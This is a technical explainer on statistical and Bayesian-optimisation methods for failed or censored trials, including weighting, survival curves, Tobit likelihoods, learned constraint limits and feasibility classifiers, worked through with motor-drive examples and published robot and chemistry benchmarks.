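If the log includes the wind, the engineer can correct the drone's average. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting*, which Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, applied to patients who left a trial or departed from its treatment plan, gives each finished run a weight of one divided by the chance that a run in its conditions finishes. All calm runs finish, so their weight is 1. A fifth of windy runs finish, so their weight is 5. The weighted average is

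(50 × 1 × 2 + 10 × 5 × 12) / (50 × 1 + 10 × 5) = 700 / 100 = 7.

Each windy run that finished now counts for itself and for four that tripped.

The correction also requires wind readings from the tripped runs, because without them the engineer can't work out that only a fifth of windy runs finish. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that such information about lost cases is often unavailable. On a machine, the engineer can collect it easily by planning ahead, for instance by giving the wind sensor a power supply that the cutout does not interrupt.

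If nobody recorded the wind, the engineer knows only that 60% of all runs finish, so every finished run gets the same weight and the average stays at 3.67. A weather forecast that was right for 80% of the windy runs and 80% of the calm ones would help a little. Of the 50 runs forecast as windy, 18 finish, at an average cost of 6.44. Of the 50 forecast as calm, 42 finish, at an average of 2.48. Weighting by the forecast gives 4.46, which removes less than a quarter of the error. No test on the recorded data can show that the log includes every condition that matters.

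When conditions change during a run, the program estimates the chance of getting through each interval, multiplies these chances, and divides 1 by the result to get the run's weight. A run that survives two gusts, each with an even chance of tripping the cutout, gets a weight of 4. These weights can become very large, so many analysts use *stabilised* weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with, for example, the overall chance of finishing. For the drone this gives weights of 0.6 and 3, and the average is still 7.

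Stabilised weights can cause an error if the model of the outcome is wrong. Xuan and colleagues describe a control group of 800 patients in which 320 have an event in the first month. Half of the other 480 then drop out, and 60 of the 240 who stay have an event in the second month. Ordinary weights of 2 restore the second-month total to the 120 events among 480 patients expected without dropout. An analysis that wrongly assumes a constant rate over both months then gives 0.344 events per patient per month, the same as with complete data. The stabilised weights are 1, so the second month gets too little weight and the same analysis gives 0.365.

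### When there is nothing left to weight

If every windy run trips, the weight for wind is one divided by zero. The finished runs are all calm, and their average is 2 however they are weighted. Data are missing here as they were at gain 8, but now for a combination of setting and weather. If the engineer knows that a windy run would have a cost between 0 and 20, the true average lies between 1 and 11, and the engineer cannot use the log to narrow that range.

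The estimate becomes unreliable before the overlap disappears completely. Suppose 98% of windy runs trip, so that on average one of the 50 finishes, with a weight of 50, and that half of the windy runs would cost 6 and half 18. If one windy run finishes, the estimate is 4 if that run cost 6 and 10 if it cost 18. In about 36% of campaigns no windy run finishes, and the estimate is 2.

*Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (2025) reports a simulation study in which severe near-violations of positivity made weighted survival estimates differ greatly from the true values. Under the worst conditions, untreated patients appeared to survive longer than treated patients, although treated patients actually survived longer. The pattern was similar for samples of 50 and 1,000 patients.

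Hospital records give a real example. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026) examined patients who took a respiratory virus test, only some of whom also had blood tests such as BNP, a marker of heart strain. For 626 patient episodes, the estimated chance of a BNP measurement was below 1%, and only three had one. Among the episodes with a BNP result, 9.28% of virus tests were positive. Weighting to correct for selective testing raised this to 10.87%, but capping the few most extreme weights, a routine step, reversed the direction of the correction and gave 8.54%.

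One option is to estimate a narrower quantity. Much of the guidance from Liu and colleagues is about choosing which quantity to estimate when overlap is poor. For the drone, that could be the average cost in winds where a fair share of runs finish.

Another option is to model the cost as a function of both the setting and the weather. Stenger and colleagues call this contextual Bayesian optimisation, in which operating conditions become extra inputs to the surrogate model. It suits conditions that are known before the trial and stay roughly constant during it. The model can then estimate a cost of 2 for calm and 12 for wind, and average them in the right proportions. If no windy run finishes, the estimate for wind is again an extrapolation.

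The engineer can also work out how much the unknown part matters. Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, adjust for the recorded causes of a loss and then measure how sensitive the result is to unrecorded ones. In the drone example without wind readings, let x be the average cost that the tripped runs would have had. The true average is then

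0.6 × 3.67 + 0.4 × x = 2.2 + 0.4x.

The rival setting has a cost of 5, so it is the better choice if x, the average cost the tripped runs would have had, is more than 7. The engineer only needs to know whether x is above 7, not its exact value. Anyone who has watched the drone struggle in the wind can probably judge that.

### Totals and averages of partial records

A failed trial often leaves a partial record, and scoring it like a complete one can be misleading. Suppose a full run lasts 30 seconds and each setting accumulates a penalty as it runs. Setting A accumulates 1 per second and finishes. Setting B accumulates 4 per second and trips after 5 seconds. Setting C has a growing oscillation that adds 0.2t per second at time t, and it also trips after 5 seconds.

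| Setting | Recorded total | Recorded average per second | Total over a full run | Average over a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 120 | 4 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 90 | 3 |

A has the worst recorded total because only A ran long enough to accumulate its full cost. A search that minimises this total can improve its score by failing sooner, and a reinforcement-learning agent can face the same incentive when a crash ends an episode. Dividing by the recorded time puts A ahead of B but still ranks C first. This average is reliable only if the missing part of the run resembles the recorded part. Growing oscillations break that assumption and are a common reason for a cutout to trip.

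Early stopping can also make a good setting look bad. Suppose a setting has a cost of 3 per second for the first 5 seconds, while it settles, and 0.2 per second after that. Its total over a full run is 20, which beats A. If an unrelated power cut ends the run at 5 seconds, its recorded average is 3, and it looks three times as bad as A. Comparing all settings over their first 5 seconds treats them equally, but it favors settings that start well, and C would win again.

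Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data*, tuned software for speed with a program that stopped slow runs early. For each stopped run, they knew only that the full running time was longer than the time at the stop. A model that left out the stopped runs and a model that treated the stopping times as complete results both made substantially larger prediction errors than one that treated the stopping times as lower bounds.

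### Estimating how long runs last

Sometimes the engineer wants to know how likely a run is to reach its time limit. *Survival curves* answer this, and the standard method for estimating them comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. It splits the time into steps, estimates the chance of getting through each step from the runs still going at that point, and multiplies:

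S(t) = product of (n − d) / n over all failure times up to t,

where n is the number of runs still going just before a failure time and d is the number that fail at it.

Suppose five runs at one setting each have a limit of 10 seconds. Two fail, at 4 and 9 seconds. An operator stops one at 6 seconds because someone else needs the test bench. The other two reach the limit.

| Time | Runs still going | Event | Factor | Estimated share surviving |
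|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | One fails | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 6 s | 4 | Operator stops one | 1 | 0.8 |
| 9 s | 3 | One fails | 2/3 | 0.533 |
| 10 s | 2 | Both reach the limit | 1 | 0.533 |

Leaving out the stopped run gives 2/4 = 0.5, which ignores the fact that it got past 4 seconds. Counting it as a failure gives 2/5 = 0.4. With only five runs, these differences are small compared with the standard error, which is about 0.25 for the estimate of 0.533 by Kaplan and Meier's variance formula. With 5,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.008, but the differences would stay the same size.

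The error from leaving out stopped cases can be much larger. In Kaplan and Meier's example, 100 items are tested for two years; 30 survive the first year and 15 of those survive the second. Another 1,000 items are tested for only one year, and 250 survive it. The first-year survival rate is 280/1,100, or 0.255, and the second-year rate is 15/30, or 0.5. Multiplying them gives an estimated two-year survival rate of 0.127. Leaving out the 250 items still working when their test ended lowers the estimate to 15/850, or 0.018.

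The curve ends at 10 seconds because the five runs contain no information about what happens later. The chance of lasting 20 seconds could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.533. For the same reason, nobody can estimate the average time to failure without further assumptions. Kaplan and Meier describe a substitute, the average life up to a chosen time, which is the area under the curve up to that time. For 10 seconds, it is 4 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.533 = 8.5 seconds. Hutter and colleagues rejected classical survival models for their search because the predictions were undefined beyond the largest complete result.

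Applying the method to accumulated cost needs care, because the total at which a run stops can be strongly related to its full cost even when the stopping time is unrelated to the run. For example, a power cut at 5 seconds stops a run that costs 1 per second at a total of 5, and a run that costs 4 per second at a total of 20.

### When the operator stops a run for a reason

Now suppose the operator stopped the run at 6 seconds because the machine was shaking. If p is the chance that this run would have reached 10 seconds, the estimate for all five runs is (2 + p)/5. The survival curve sets p to 2/3, the fraction of the other runs still going at 6 seconds that reached 10. That is reasonable if the run was stopped for an unrelated reason, such as someone needing the test bench. For a shaking machine, p is probably lower, and at p = 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.42. Without any assumption about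 p, the estimate can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

We cannot tell from the times alone which case applies. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered people exposed to several causes of death. When one cause kills someone, we cannot observe when the others would have done so. He proved that a model with independent causes can reproduce any such data exactly, so a good fit is no evidence of independence. In his example with two causes, the true chance of surviving to time 10 if only the first cause were present is 0.37. Assuming independence gives 0.14 if the two causes are weakly related and 0.0025 if they are more strongly related. These estimates are too low because the second cause tends to remove those who would have survived the first for longest. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right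 censor each other*, describe the same problem for a machine that can fail in two ways.

Kaplan and Meier recommended recording an additional variable that is strongly related to the cause of the loss, so that losses are closer to random within groups of similar runs. For the shaking machine, that variable is vibration. Suppose two of the five runs were shaking at 6 seconds: the one the operator stopped and the one that failed at 9 seconds. Only half of the shaking runs continued, so the one that did gets a weight of 2. The runs still going at 9 seconds have a total weight of 4, and the failed run accounts for 2 of that, so the estimated survival is 4/5 × 2/4 = 0.4 instead of 0.533. Two shaking runs are far too few for a reliable weight, but the calculation would be the same with two hundred.

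If an automatic rule stops every run above a fixed vibration level, each stop depends only on a value in the log, so the data are missing at random. But no run above that level continues, so there is no overlap, and the engineer cannot tell from the log how many of the stopped runs would have recovered. The engineer could find out by letting a randomly chosen one in ten of them continue and giving each run that continues a weight of 10. This is practical if the machine takes a few minutes to reset after a failure, but not if a failure would wreck it.

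## Using a failed trial as a bound on the missing value

When a stopped run can't continue, its full cost stays unknown. But if the cost can only grow during a run, the total at the stop is a lower bound on the full cost. A surrogate model can use that bound directly, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty for the failed run.

### A density for finished trials, a tail for stopped ones

Software often fits a statistical model by maximising its *likelihood*, which measures how probable the recorded data are under the model. Suppose the model predicts that the cost at a setting follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the trial finishes with a cost of y, it contributes the height of the curve at y,

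(1/σ) φ((y − μ)/σ),

where φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the trial stops at κ, every full cost above κ would have left the same record. The trial therefore contributes the whole area under the curve above κ,

1 − Φ((κ − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard curve to the left of z. Multiplying these contributions over all trials gives the *Tobit likelihood*, which *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) traces to a 1958 paper by the economist James Tobin.

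For a stop at 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the area above 10 is 0.16 if the predicted mean is 8, 0.84 if it is 12 and almost 1 if it is 20. A stopped trial is therefore evidence against a model that predicts a low value, but only the neighbouring trials and the model's starting assumptions can distinguish a missing value of 20 from one of 200.

Now suppose the model predicts 8 ± 2 before the trial, and the trial stops at 10. That rules out every cost below 10 and leaves the upper tail of the bell curve, whose mean is

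μ + σ φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (κ − μ)/σ.

Here a is 1, so the expected cost is 8 + 2 × 0.2420/0.1587 = 11.05. The standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.89. The table compares this result with two simpler treatments. The neighbour in the table is a setting whose estimated cost also started at 8 ± 2 and whose cost has a correlation of 0.9 with the cost at the stopped setting.

| Treatment of the stop at 10 | Prediction at the stopped setting | Prediction at the neighbour |
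|---|---|---|
| Drop the trial | 8 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 |
| Record a cost of 10 | 10 ± 0 | 9.8 ± 0.9 |
| Use 10 as a lower bound | 11.05 ± 0.89 | 10.7 ± 1.2 |

Recording 10 treats the lowest cost that the record allows as the known cost. The error is larger if the model had predicted 15 ± 2, because recording 10 then lowers the prediction by 5. This makes the setting look better, even though the stop was consistent with the original prediction. Treating 10 as a lower bound raises the prediction only slightly, from 15 to 15.04.

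The figure of 11.05 assumes that the stop reveals only that the cost is at least 10. If an operator stopped the run because the machine was shaking, the censoring is informative and the true expected cost is probably higher.

### Stopping runs to save time

*Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) credits Hutter and colleagues with the first study of Bayesian optimisation with censored results. They were minimising a program's running time, so worse settings took longer to test. Their search stopped a run when its time reached the best time so far multiplied by a *slack factor*, such as 1.3.

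Their surrogate model was a random forest, a set of decision trees each fitted to a different random resample of the data. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions, and the spread of those predictions measures its uncertainty. The method first fits the forest to the finished runs. It then fills in a time for each stopped run, refits the forest to all the runs, and repeats these two steps until the predictions settle or it reaches a limit on repetitions.

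An older procedure (Schmee and Hahn, 1979) fills in the best single value, the mean of the upper tail, which would be 11.05 in the example above. But if every tree receives 11.05, their predictions at that setting will be nearly the same, and the forest will show almost no uncertainty about an unobserved result. Hutter and colleagues therefore spread the filled-in values over the tail. If the trees' resamples contain three copies of the stopped run, the copies receive 10.4, 10.8 and 11.5, which divide the tail into four equally likely parts.

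They also gave some trees the low values for all stopped runs and other trees the high values. With independent draws, high and low values would partly cancel out in an average over several stopped runs. For four runs, the uncertainty of that average would be half as large as it should be. The spread-out values gave the highest likelihood of all the treatments they compared.

One formula in the paper appears to have a reversed sign. For the upper tail to have an area of 1, the divisor of its density must be 1 − Φ((κ − μ)/σ), which is 0.16 in the example. The paper prints 1 − Φ((μ − κ)/σ), which is 0.84. With that divisor, the area is 0.19 and the computed mean is 2.1, even though the cost is at least 10.

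The test covered seven tuning problems. Five involved CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program with 76 parameters, and two involved SPEAR, a logic solver with 26. For each problem, the team ran ten two-day searches without censoring and ten with each of five slack factors. They reported better results with censoring on all seven, and statistically significant improvements on four. On one problem, however, the published median is 13,600 seconds both with and without censoring.

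The largest improvement in the median was 126-fold, from 1,030 seconds to 8.15, on one of the SPEAR problems, but it was not statistically significant because the ten searches varied so much. Stopping too early could also make the results worse. On one CPLEX problem, the median was 639 seconds with a slack factor of 1, compared with 233 without censoring and 194 with a slack factor of 1.1.

In this study, the program stopped runs to save time, not because they were dangerous. It chose the limit itself and stopped a run only because the cost was already high. With a cutout that trips on current, the program does not choose the limit, and the run stops because of the current rather than the cost.

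### Later models, and how well they predict beyond the limit

Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations*, trained neural networks with the Tobit likelihood, which requires one fit instead of repeatedly filling in the missing values. They compared four ways of handling stopped trials on artificial functions. On the Branin function with light censoring, the typical prediction error was 24.6 when the network treated stopped trials as complete, 15.1 when they dropped those trials, 14.0 when they filled in the mean over five rounds, and 8.2 with the Tobit likelihood. On two other functions, dropping the stopped trials worked about as well as the Tobit likelihood, and slightly better under the heaviest censoring. The finished trials probably contained enough information on those functions.

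They then used the model to tune a logic solver and the training of neural networks. The new search found faster settings than the random forest on all three solver tasks. On the eight training tasks, its median was better on five and worse on three. The new search also chose its trials differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the likelihood.

In the training tasks, the cost was the time a network took to reach a target accuracy. Some training runs diverged, and Eggensperger and colleagues recorded these as having reached the 100-second time limit. A bound on the cost makes sense here because a diverged run is not approaching the target accuracy.

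The choice of stopping time also affects what the model can learn. *Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization* tuned the order and method a database uses to combine its tables when answering a query. If every run stops after one second, a plan that needs 1.2 seconds leaves the same record as one that needs two hours. The method therefore looks for the shortest time limit at which stopping a run would make the model confident that the plan is worse than the best one known. In a test on one query, this rule found faster plans with less running time than the alternatives. Stopping each run once it had taken as long as the best plan so far gave the worst final plan.

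With the tail areas included, a Gaussian process's predictions no longer follow a bell curve, so the usual formulas are not exact, and the calculations become slow for large data sets. Zhang, Kang and Li (2026), in *Efficient Gaussian Process Modeling for Large Replicated and Censored Data*, made the calculations manageable by basing each prediction on a small set of nearby settings. They tested the method on simulated water flow through a borehole, with 3,993 measurements at 2,000 settings, and hid the exact values of the highest fifth. The table shows how well each treatment predicted new results above the limit.

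| Treatment of values above the limit | Mean squared error | Share of 95% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| Full values available | 1.5 | 97% |
| Used as lower bounds | 206 | 32% |
| Dropped | 476 | 13% |
| Recorded at the limit | 1,425 | 3% |

Using the bounds cut the error by more than half compared with dropping the values. But the model's 95% intervals contained only 32% of the results, so they were far too narrow. Bounds can therefore help a search avoid poor settings, but they do not give reliable estimates of the results there and add little to coverage.

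Zhang and colleagues also analysed a real industrial experiment in which 46% of the measurements were above a detection limit. For new measurements known to be above the limit, their method predicted a value above it in 65% to 69% of cases. Models fitted with the limit recorded as the result did so in at most 31% of cases.

### When the failed setting would have had the best cost

In the motor drive, the running cost is only 0.4 when the cutout trips at gain 8. This is a valid lower bound but of little use. If the model predicts 1 ± 1 at gain 8, the bound raises the expected cost only to 1.46. That is still below the cost of 2 at gain 7, so the search may well propose gain 8 again, and a second stop at 0.4 would add no information.

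A higher bound would keep the search away from failed settings, but it would be false. In *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2019) proposed a model in which every failed trial has a cost above some unknown level, and every successful trial a cost below it. The program estimates the level from the data.

They wanted to avoid a problem from earlier work with Apollo, a humanoid robot that balanced a pole. The team had chosen a fixed penalty for failures, but then a controller that kept the pole upright had a higher cost than the penalty. They had to raise the penalty, discard the data and start again.

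With the new model, Apollo completed a campaign of 80 five-parameter trials, 65 of which failed. The first success came at trial 52, with a cost of 0.569, and the program estimated the level, which is the assumed minimum cost of every failed trial, at 0.602. At trial 69 a barely stable controller had a cost of 51.64, and the estimate jumped to 51.52. The team did not have to restart, but the assumed minimum for the failed trials rose about 86-fold without any new information about those trials.

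Whether a crash implies a high cost depends on its cause. A controller that lets the pole fall has a growing error, so assigning it a high cost is reasonable. A current cutout gives no information about tracking error. After trials at gains 1 to 7, this model would put the cost of gain 8 above about 50, although its true cost is 1. A smooth model would then also predict a higher cost at gain 7, the best feasible setting, as with floor padding.

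The cutout shows that the current exceeded the limit, whatever the cost would have been, so the bound should be placed on the constraint rather than the cost.

### Learning the limit as well

The 2019 paper had already applied the same model to constraints, and Marco and colleagues based their 2021 method on this. The method uses one Gaussian process for the cost and another for the constraint. The cost model uses only successful trials, while the constraint model uses both successes and failures.

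Let g be the true value of the constrained quantity at a setting, such as the peak current, and let c be the unknown limit. A successful trial that returns a measurement y contributes

N(y; g, σ²) if g ≤ c, and 0 otherwise,

where N is the height at y of a bell curve with mean g, and σ is the measurement noise. A failed trial contributes

1 if g ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

All values of g above the limit c are therefore equally compatible with a failure. If the model predicts g with mean μ and standard deviation s, the probability of a failure is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/s). This is the tail area from the Tobit likelihood, but it applies to the constraint instead of the cost, and the program has to estimate the limit.

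The program estimates c together with the kernel's length scale. It requires c to be above the largest value measured in any successful trial, and starts by assuming c is only slightly above that value.

In the motor drive, trials at gains 1 to 7 return currents of 10 to 70 A, and the trial at gain 8 fails. The limit is therefore at least 70 A. If the model extrapolates the current at gain 8 to 80 A, the limit is at most 80 A. The search weights the expected improvement at each setting by the estimated probability of success, so gain 8 now scores poorly even though its predicted cost is still 1. The failure does not change the predicted cost at gain 7.

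The starting assumption about c can reduce coverage. If the search succeeds at gains 1 to 5 and then fails at gain 8, the data are consistent with any limit between 50 and 80 A. An estimate just above 50 A would make gains 6 and 7 look likely to fail, although both are feasible.

### The comparison with penalties

Marco and colleagues compared their method with three penalties for failed trials. The high penalty was an upper bound on the cost function. Such a bound is available for artificial functions but usually not for a machine. The middle penalty was the cost function's value in the first trial. The adaptive penalty was a form of floor padding in which the program updated the values assigned to all failures after each trial.

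The comparison also included three methods that model constraints. Constrained expected improvement had the advantages of using the true limit and receiving a measurement of the constraint even after a failure. PIBU learned only from success and failure labels and explored outward from its starting point. SafeOpt, the safe search algorithm, also used the true limit.

The tests used three artificial cost functions with 10, 6 and 2 parameters. The safe settings made up half the space and formed separate boxes that alternated with unsafe ones, like the squares of a chessboard. Each method started from a random safe setting and ran 100 trials, and the team repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average percentage of trials that were safe.

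| Method | 10 parameters | 6 parameters | 2 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle penalty | 50.5 | 63.5 | 70.4 |
| High penalty | 53.0 | 64.5 | 70.0 |
| Adaptive penalty | 51.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| Marco and colleagues' method | 77.9 | 69.4 | 79.4 |
| PIBU | 86.1 | 80.9 | 96.1 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 92.9 | 48.1 | 75.1 |
| SafeOpt | – | – | 100 |

Random sampling would score about 50%, so with 10 parameters the penalties hardly helped the search avoid failures. The new method ran more safe trials than all three penalties on every function, and its average regret was also lower. With 6 parameters it had the lowest regret of all the methods tested. Constrained expected improvement did better with 10 parameters and with 2, as expected given its extra information.

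The methods with the most safe trials did not necessarily find the best settings. PIBU stayed close to its starting point and missed better safe regions in the 6-parameter and 2-parameter tests. SafeOpt, which the team could run only with 2 parameters, had no failures but never left its first safe region. The safe space in that test is two equal squares that touch only at a corner, so SafeOpt left at least half of the safe settings unexplored.

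The estimated limit differed from the true one by about 5% of the constraint's range on all three functions. It was slightly too high on average, which Marco and colleagues attribute to the starting assumption.

### The jumping robot

The hardware test used Solo, a light four-legged robot with eight motors. The search adjusted four controller gains to make the robot jump as high as possible. Higher jumps need more current, and too much current makes the voltage drop. The control boards then switch off all the motors, and the robot lands badly. The search constrained the sum of the eight motors' peak currents.

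Ten of the campaign's 50 trials failed. The failures were in one corner of the search space, which had high values for the gains that set how strongly the knees and hips react to position errors. The search found most of its high jumps between trials 12 and 34, interspersed with the failures. It then moved to safer settings that produced lower jumps.

The best setting came from trial 26, close to the failures. In ten repeat jumps it reached an average height of 0.784 m, compared with 0.65 m for the best jump in earlier work with manual tuning. Marco and colleagues report an improvement of about 34%, which they measure from the robot's resting height of 0.25 m:

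(0.784 − 0.25) / (0.65 − 0.25) = 1.34.

The improvement is 21% when measured from the ground. The test was a single campaign with no other search method for comparison, so it shows that the approach works on a real robot but not that it works better than a penalty would have.

The program estimated the current limit at 112.34 A, and the best jump used 104.48 A. If an engineer had set a cautious limit of 100 A, the search would have avoided that setting. The team didn't have an independent measure of the true limit, so the accuracy of the estimate is unknown. In the 2019 paper's test on Apollo, the true limit was known. Marco and colleagues set a limit of 13 cm on how far the robot's hand could move and withheld it from the model, which estimated 12.75 cm.

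Stenger and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need additional Gaussian processes and a modified acquisition function. Some later work avoids this. *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (2024) uses virtual data points, which are the pessimistic predictions that Stenger and Abel enter for failed trials. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) deals with searches in which a person compares trials instead of scoring them. It adds the crash labels to the comparison data without a separate constraint model.

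The method for learning a limit also needs measurements of the constrained quantity from successful trials. If the motor drive had no ammeter, the log would record only that gains 1 to 7 worked and gain 8 failed, and the search would have to predict further failures from those labels alone.

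## Predicting which settings will fail

A log that shows only which trials succeeded is enough to train a second model alongside the cost model. This second model, a *classifier*, predicts the chance that a trial at a given setting will succeed. A failure at gain 8 lowers the predicted chance of success at gain 8 and at similar gains.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka list Gaussian processes, logistic regression, random forests and neural networks as suitable classifiers. Hickman and colleagues used a Gaussian process in the Anubis study. This classifier gives each setting a hidden score s, which can take any value, and an S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a probability of success. A score of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88%, and −2 means 12%. The software fits the scores to the recorded successes and failures while keeping the scores of similar settings close together.

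Success and failure labels alone give little information about where failures begin. Suppose the motor drive has no ammeter, gains 1 to 5 have succeeded and gain 8 has failed. A simple classifier might draw a straight line from a success probability of 1 at gain 5 to 0 at gain 8, which gives 0.67 at gain 6 and 0.33 at gain 7.

Measurements of the constrained quantity help locate the boundary between feasible and infeasible settings. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization under Partial Observations*, Wang and Li compared two models on 36 evenly spaced settings, half of which returned no constraint value. A classifier trained only on success-or-failure labels predicted three separate feasible regions. A model that also used the values measured in successful trials, much as Marco and colleagues do, predicted one connected region that covered most of the true one.

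The failures used to train the classifier also need to be caused by the settings. Tfaily, Diouane and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian optimization with hidden constraints for aircraft design*, describe simulations that crashed because a cloud platform lost contact with the simulation models. They advise fixing such faults instead of modelling them. If a loose cable stops a trial at gain 5, a classifier trained on that failure will wrongly rate gain 5 and nearby gains as more likely to fail.

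### Three ways to combine the models

The search now has two numbers for each candidate setting. Suppose candidate A has an expected improvement of 4 and a 0.3 chance of success, while candidate B has an expected improvement of 2 and a 0.9 chance of success.

The oldest method multiplies the two numbers, which gives 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B. If a failed trial brings no improvement, and failure is independent of cost, the product is the average improvement from the trial. With several constraints, the usual formula multiplies the chances of meeting each one. This assumes the constraints are independent, but the review *Constrained Bayesian Optimization* cites results in which modelling their dependence made no significant difference.

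A cut-off excludes every setting whose chance of success is below it, and the search then ranks the rest by expected improvement alone. With a cut-off of 0.2, both candidates remain and A ranks first, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 leaves only B.

The third method interpolates between the two numbers:

score = (1 − w) × expected improvement + w × success chance, with w = cᵗ,

where c is the share of trials that have failed so far and t is a number the user chooses. The search starts out bold and becomes more cautious as failures accumulate. With t = 1, it chooses A until about 77% of trials have failed, and B after that. Because c is less than 1, a larger t makes the search bolder. The Anubis paper describes the effect of t the other way round, but it also uses t = 1,000 to switch the classifier off, which agrees with the formula.

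Interpolation adds an improvement in cost to a probability, so its result depends on the units of cost. Hickman and colleagues therefore rescale the measured costs before each fit. Multiplication and cut-offs give the same ranking in any unit.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.2 | 1.8 | B |
| Product, with success chances capped at 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |
| Cut-off of 0.2 | 4 | 2 | A |
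| Cut-off of 0.5 | excluded | 2 | B |
| Interpolation, t = 1, 20% of trials failed | 3.26 | 1.78 | A |
| Interpolation, t = 1, 80% of trials failed | 1.04 | 1.12 | B |

The capped version treats every setting with a success chance above 0.5 as equally promising. Hickman and colleagues found that this kept the search from getting trapped in regions where success was almost certain. They used the capped version for both the product and the interpolated score in their benchmark.

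In the motor drive, suppose the best cost so far is 10, at gain 5, and the cost model predicts 5 at gain 6 and 2 at gain 7. With the straight-line classifier and no cap, multiplying the predicted improvement by the chance of success gives 5 × 0.67 = 3.3 at gain 6 and 8 × 0.33 = 2.7 at gain 7, so the search tries gain 6. That trial succeeds, which raises the chance of success at gain 7 to 0.5. The search tries gain 7 next and reaches the best feasible setting without another failure.

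### The Anubis benchmark

Hickman and colleagues compared eleven strategies on four artificial test surfaces, each with two continuous parameters and some infeasible regions. Each strategy ran 100 times per surface, with 100 trials per run. The strategies rated each setting by its *upper confidence bound*, an optimistic estimate of its result, instead of by expected improvement. The study ranked the strategies by cumulative regret, the sum over all trials of the gap between the best result so far and the best possible one. Cumulative regret is lower when a strategy finds good settings early. The table shows nine of the strategies, with ranks averaged over the four surfaces.

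| Strategy | Average rank (1 is best, 11 is worst) | Failed trials, lowest and highest surface |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 8.6 | 28–56% |
| Ignore failures | 8.7 | 63–94% |
| Record the cost model's own prediction | 8.8 | 66–94% |
| Floor padding | 6.6 | 3–9% |
| Product | 4.4 | 6–50% |
| Cut-off of 0.2 | 6.2 | 9–84% |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 4.4 | 9–50% |
| Cut-off of 0.8 | 4.5 | 7–16% |
| Interpolation, t = 1 | 4.4 | 6–51% |

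Searches that ignored failed trials had more failures than random search on every surface, because they kept proposing the same infeasible settings. Floor padding had the fewest failures on three of the four surfaces, but it ranked well behind the moderate classifier methods. Hickman and colleagues attribute this to penalties that also affect good settings nearby. The ranks do not show how large the differences in regret were.

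On the Dejong surface, the failure rate was close to one minus the cut-off: 84% with a cut-off of 0.2, 50% with 0.5 and 16% with 0.8. This would be expected if the search kept choosing settings just inside the cut-off and the classifier's probabilities were about right. In that case, a user who chooses a cut-off is in effect choosing a failure rate.

The study recommends a cut-off of 0.5 or interpolation with t = 1 for general use, and a cut-off close to 0.8 when failures are very inconvenient. On these four surfaces, a cut-off of 0.8 ranked almost as well as the general-purpose choices and had about half as many failures. None of these scores limits the total number of failures, so a campaign that can tolerate only a fixed number needs an additional rule.

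### Materials and drug molecules

The other two tests used lists of candidates from earlier research. In the first, the goal was to find a perovskite, a type of crystal used in solar cells, with suitable electronic properties. Of 1,276 possible compositions, 111 passed the stability checks, and 7 of those met both targets. Each run ended when the search found one of the seven.

The second test used 270 possible inhibitors of a protein involved in leukaemia. Chemists had tried to make 96 of them and succeeded with 71. Hickman and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in the missing results, and about 21% of the 270 counted as impossible to make. One version of the task was to find the most potent molecule, and another was to find all 13 that offered the best trade-offs between effects on three proteins.

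The study reports what percentage of the list was searched and what percentage of trials failed. The table converts the average percentages into approximate numbers of trials, with failures in brackets.

| Strategy | Suitable perovskite | Most potent molecule | All 13 trade-off molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 174 (156) | 136 (36) | 258 (55) |
| Ignore failures | 114 (99) | 21 (7) | 137 (42) |
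| Floor padding | 54 (43) | 32 (8) | 146 (20) |
| Product | 64 (54) | 22 (6) | 134 (38) |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 52 (39) | 29 (8) | 158 (26) |
| Cut-off of 0.8 | 74 (58) | 44 (9) | 209 (24) |

In the perovskite task, floor padding was almost as good as the best classifier method. A likely reason is that 91% of the compositions were unstable, so a penalty that spread to similar compositions was usually justified. According to the paper, a cut-off of 0.5 avoided about 180 failures compared with ignoring them, but the reported averages imply about 60. The larger figure seems to come from applying a 14% reduction to the whole list of compositions instead of to the trials.

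In the search for the most potent molecule, ignoring failures was the fastest strategy. The software never proposes the same item on a list twice, so the search could not get stuck. Most molecules could be made, so a classifier had few failures to prevent, and it could steer the search away from good candidates. The cautious cut-off of 0.8 had the lowest failure rate, 20% compared with 33% for ignoring failures. But it needed twice as many trials, so it had slightly more failures in total.

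Finding all 13 molecules required knowing much more of the list, and here caution did reduce failures. Floor padding did particularly well. It led to about half as many failures as ignoring failed trials did, and took only a few more trials.

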